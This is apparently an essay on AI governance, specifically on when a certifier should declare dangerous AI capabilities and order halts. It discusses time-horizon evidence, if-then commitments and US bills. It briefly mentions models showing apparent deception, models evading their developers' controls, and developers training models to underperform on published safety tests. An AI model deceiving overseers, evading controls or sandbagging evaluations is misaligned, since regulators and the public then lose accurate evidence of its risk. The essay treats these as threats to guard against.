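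Equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can show which model is better but not by how much.

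Harm might stay near zero through several doublings and then jump, for example when a model first becomes able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. A certifier can therefore learn more by comparing a delay with the warning time. If an alert comes one doubling before the dangerous level, there are 3.6 months to act. Six weeks of confirmation would use 38% of that time, and a delay as long as the one in 2014 would end almost a month after the model became dangerous.

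Waiting also helps only if it brings better evidence, and with AI it may not. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling time, that interval covers 13 months of progress. A certifier whose trigger was a 24-hour horizon could not have told whether the model met it. METR has since added harder tasks, but some sources of error remain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% across different treatments of the data on human workers. But the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress.

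Another six weeks of the same tests would not remove that kind of error. The certifier should wait only if it can name the evidence it expects and explain how that evidence could change the decision. Suppose a six-week study would settle the matter, but waiting for it would add $5 billion to the harm if the danger was real. With the same costs for a halt as before, the certifier should halt at once only if the probability of real danger is above 80%. If waiting would add $40 billion, the threshold would fall to 33%. The certifier cannot determine from the 3.6-month doubling time which estimate of the added harm is closer to the truth.

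### Three answers to the evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by 30 countries, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their measures may prove unnecessary or useless, but if they wait for stronger evidence, it may be too late to protect people. The report's own yearly schedule proved too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, explains that the report's writers have started to publish updates between editions.

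One answer is to declare early, because developers can resume training after a needless halt but nobody can recall a pathogen or a stolen model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, adds a psychological argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He describes a 1960s experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke rarely did. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they fear looking foolish, rather than because they fear wasting effort.

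Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* quotes Yudkowsky's observation that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door. He cannot remember one that turned out to be real. People still leave the building, because they know that nobody will laugh at them for leaving once the alarm has rung.

AI has had no clear alarm signal. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, people once proposed victory at chess or Go, or passing the Turing test, as signs that human-level AI was close, but few people were alarmed when AI achieved them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that companies should behave as if they had written their commitments in 2020. It argues that they might have promised then to pause if a model showed what looked like deception, and that they should pause now because models have done so.

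A respected certifier could serve as the missing fire alarm, since its declaration would give every developer an excuse to act at the same time. But leaving a building takes ten minutes and a halt would last far longer, so the comparison supports early testing much better than an early halt. The argument from 2020 is also fairly weak, because someone who would have paused then and won't now may be rationalizing, or may have learned that models can show these behaviours without causing a disaster. We could tell which if people had recorded why they chose each warning sign.

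A second answer is to demand strong evidence before ordering anything as expensive as a halt. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 is the clearest current example. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers some of the best evidence for this view, although he criticizes forecasts of AI progress rather than halts. He compared estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on METR's chart, with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If a trigger depended on real research ability, a certifier who relied on the METR-based estimate would declare about 18 months too early, even if ability on METR's tasks and real research ability grew at the same rate.

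A false halt would also reduce trust, and if it applied to only some companies, it would give the others an advantage. But a certifier that demands strong evidence may not get it until after the harm. METR finds that AI becomes harder to measure as it improves, and companies that would lose money from a halt hold most of the data on how AI performs in real work, including the data Naam used.

A third answer is to declare early but attach limited, reversible measures. Holden Karnofsky's proposal, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), comes close to this. An if-then commitment requires certain protections if a model has a dangerous capability, which he calls a tripwire. In his example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that an attempt to make and release a weapon of mass destruction would have a substantial chance of success.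 He suggests more than 10% as a possible figure, for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise. (This describes what the model can do, and is separate from the probability at which a certifier should declare.)

The protections start when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, which leaves a safety buffer. Karnofsky's best argument is the political one that people who expect the danger soon and people who think it will never come can agree to the same commitment, since the second group thinks it will require little more than some tests. He accepts that testers will probably never completely rule out a tripwire capability, and that the approach may be too weak for anyone who thinks the risk is huge and imminent.

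His commitment can be strict, though. A developer that cannot put the protections in place must not release the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development. He would also exempt a developer if a less careful rival is about to overtake it. That makes the commitment easier to sign, but it could free every developer at once if each believed such a rival was close.

Reversible measures make sense whenever they cause little disruption and prevent a useful share of the harm. They are a poor substitute for a halt if the danger comes from training itself. The same is true if a company is about to publish a model's weights, the files that anyone could use to run it, because publication, unlike a delay, can't be reversed.

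### Standards of proof in two American bills

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A judge in Washington, DC, would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

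A court hearing protects companies from arbitrary orders, which matters after the unexplained withdrawal of June 2026. But the test of "imminent" danger is hard to apply to AI. If a novice needs six months to make a weapon with a model's help, a judge could consider the danger imminent on the day the company releases the model, or only in the sixth month, when the novice has already received most of the help.

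The draft also seems to set one standard for harms of very different sizes. If judges required danger to be more likely than not, the cost-loss rule would justify that standard only where blocking the model cost at least half the loss it would prevent. That might be true of a $1 billion accident, but for a $100 billion disaster the block would have to cost at least $50 billion. A better law would require a lower probability of danger when the possible harm is larger.

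Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite wording that would override state laws. The promise did not cover the standard of proof.

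Anthropic added protections to its own models when it merely could not rule out danger, yet it asks the government to prove an imminent catastrophe, which may seem inconsistent. The formula partly justifies the difference, because filters are much less disruptive than a ban. But it doesn't justify requiring such strong proof before the government orders only a filter.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took nearly the opposite approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with a listed "precursor" trait, without requiring anyone to show that a disaster was coming. A certifier can test for a trait much sooner than it can prove an imminent risk, but harmless systems may have the traits too. The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI.

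A trigger based on a model's traits has the same weakness as the one used in 2009, when vaccine contracts took effect because influenza had spread, however mild it was. We could correctly find that a model has a listed trait and still know little about how much harm it will do. The Anthropic draft has the opposite problem, because it requires proof of severe harm for even modest restrictions. Congress could combine the two approaches by making a listed trait enough to trigger tests and temporary protections, but requiring evidence of severity for a long ban.

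### What carries over from weather and health

Weather forecasters can adjust a threshold after thousands of warnings, but an AI certifier might make only a few declarations in a decade. If it made ten and five proved false, its long-run false-alarm ratio could plausibly be anything from 19% to 81%, which is too wide a range to show whether the threshold was right. By then the AI models would also have changed so much that the early cases might be of little use in judging later ones.

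A certifier can learn whether its findings about an AI model's capability were right even if no disaster happens, because testers can rerun a stored model with better tools. This is an advantage over epidemics, since nobody can rerun the West African outbreak with an earlier declaration. The certifier still can't learn from these tests how much harm the model would have done.

A certifier of AI triggers would depend on AI developers in almost the same way that WHO depended on governments that feared trade bans. Guinea's officials wanted WHO to use lower figures, and an AI developer may likewise prefer to share results that make a halt less likely. Even a cooperative company has secrets to protect. When Anthropic cut confidential evidence from the October assessment of its research, METR kept the right to disclose the cuts and whether its conclusions depended on them. Readers knew what kind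 of evidence was missing, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders would have had good reason to check METR's reading. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to get the full picture.

A certifier of AI triggers would also face pressure from those who would lose by a declaration, and perhaps from those who would gain, so it needs protection from both. A developer facing a halt would lobby at least as hard as governments lobbied WHO in 2009, and could threaten to sue or stop sharing data. Its rivals would gain if the halt applied only to that developer, so they might exaggerate the danger.

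The findings on the cry-wolf effect are harder to apply to AI triggers. The small effects in most studies are evidence against a very high K, but the effect seemed larger when the protection was burdensome, and few protective measures are more burdensome than a halt. Like health ministries, developers employ experts who can tell a reasonable false alarm from a careless one.

A company can stop a training run within hours, whereas foreign help against Ebola took weeks to arrange. Declaring an emergency days sooner is therefore more likely to bring the response forward with AI than with Ebola, at least when the response is to stop something rather than to build new protections.

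### Rules for a certifier

A certifier should publish in advance which capability counts, which tests it will use, and what result would lead to a declaration. Karnofsky (2024) sketches candidate tripwires that could serve as a starting point. Developers might train their models to do badly on the published tests, or stop just short of the required score. Keeping the individual tasks secret, as METR does with some of its own, would help. Criteria also go out of date quickly, so the certifier should review them at least twice a year, but apply changes only to models it has not begun to test. Otherwise people will suspect it of changing the criteria to suit a particular company.

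Findings on capability and severity should be separate, to avoid the kind of confusion that arose over influenza in 2009. Software experts might establish that a model can break into hospital networks, while people who run hospitals judge how many patients would be at risk. Two findings take longer than one, and headlines may merge them anyway. The certifier can avoid most of the delay by letting the capability finding alone trigger less disruptive measures and requiring both findings only for a halt.

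The certifier should give a probability and a short account of the evidence with each finding, so that a developer can see why a 15% chance justified temporary protections but not a ban. A low number may still reassure the wrong people, so a declaration should also state its legal effect.

A certifier's deadline should run from when it receives access to the model. Anthropic's draft would make evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment, but that wouldn't limit the assessment itself, which could take months. According to METR, about a thousand test runs should take roughly a day in theory, but broken equipment, faulty tasks and checks for cheating usually stretch the whole process to at least one or two weeks. Three weeks might therefore be a realistic deadline for a first finding, while a three-day limit on testing would produce bad evidence.

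A developer has a reason to stall if it can go ahead with its model once the deadline passes without a decision. Applying temporary protections automatically at that point would give it a reason to cooperate. But a slow or understaffed certifier could then restrict harmless models just by doing nothing. Ending the protections after a set period, such as 30 days, would contain that problem.

Like a provisional declaration, any halt should expire unless a different body renews it. But a developer might wait out the halt, and the danger might remain. If rivals outside the agreement kept improving at the current rate, their models' time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.2 during a 30-day halt. Repeated renewals would soon leave the halted developer far behind, so the first period should be long enough for the certifier to finish its tests.

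The certifier shouldn't depend on the tested company for money or information. Anthropic's draft allows developers to pay evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results. That rules out a bonus for a favourable finding, but an evaluator may still worry about getting hired again. A levy on all developers, with a public body assigning the evaluators, would reduce that worry. It would also give the government more influence over the findings, and there may be too few qualified evaluators to assign. The certifier should also have a legal right to the data it needs and should always be free to disclose that a company has withheld or removed information. The data can stay confidential, since companies will worry about leaks to competitors.

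Finally, a separate body should audit each decision after about a year, including decisions not to declare. Auditing every decision might reduce the swings that come from investigating only the latest kind of mistake. The auditors should use the dated record to judge whether the decision was reasonable before they find out what happened later. They could also rerun the stored model. A year is more than three doublings of the time horizon, so the lessons may arrive too late for the models then in use, but they could still show whether the certifier habitually overestimates danger, underestimates it or takes too long. The developer holds the model and the records, so the audit would work only if the law required the company to keep both.
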